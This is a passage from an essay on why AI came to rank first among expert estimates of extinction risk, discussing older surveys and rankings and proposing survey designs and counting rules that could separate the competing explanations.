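A shift in focus from survivable disasters to extinction fits AI's high position in Bostrom's 2002 list and its low position in books such as Rees's, which gave more weight to disasters that humanity would survive. The spread of longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority, could then have brought this ranking to a wider audience in the 2010s. But Leslie also wrote about extinction, in 1996, and did not put computers first. The shift also doesn't explain why AI passed nanotechnology weapons, since the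 two were still ranked equally in 2008, when the question was about extinction.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The individual answers to the 2008 survey, if they still exist, could show whether the people who put AI first also ranked nanotechnology low or knew the Singularity Institute's work. Asking the same people again would show how many have changed their minds since. If most have not, newcomers probably account for much of the wider acceptance of AI as a top risk.

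A new survey could test several explanations. Researchers could recruit people with no ties to the field and ask half about deaths and half about extinction. Some people in each half would first read the main arguments about AI. If AI came first only among those who had read them, persuasion would matter more than the choice of category. If AI came first for extinction but not for deaths, whether or not people had read the arguments, the category would matter more.

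A comment on the tournament quotes its finding that the forecasters most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators. If both groups expect nearly the same things by 2030, checking those predictions may give little reason to trust one group over the other about extinction.

Any future survey would also need a rule for what counts as an AI disaster. Some experts in the 2026 survey gave AI a large share of the total risk because they found it hard to imagine a catastrophe in which AI played no part. If a terrorist used an AI system to design a virus that killed a billion people, one expert might count the attack under AI and another under biotechnology, even if both considered it equally likely. Without such a rule, AI could rise in the ranking simply because people use it for more things.
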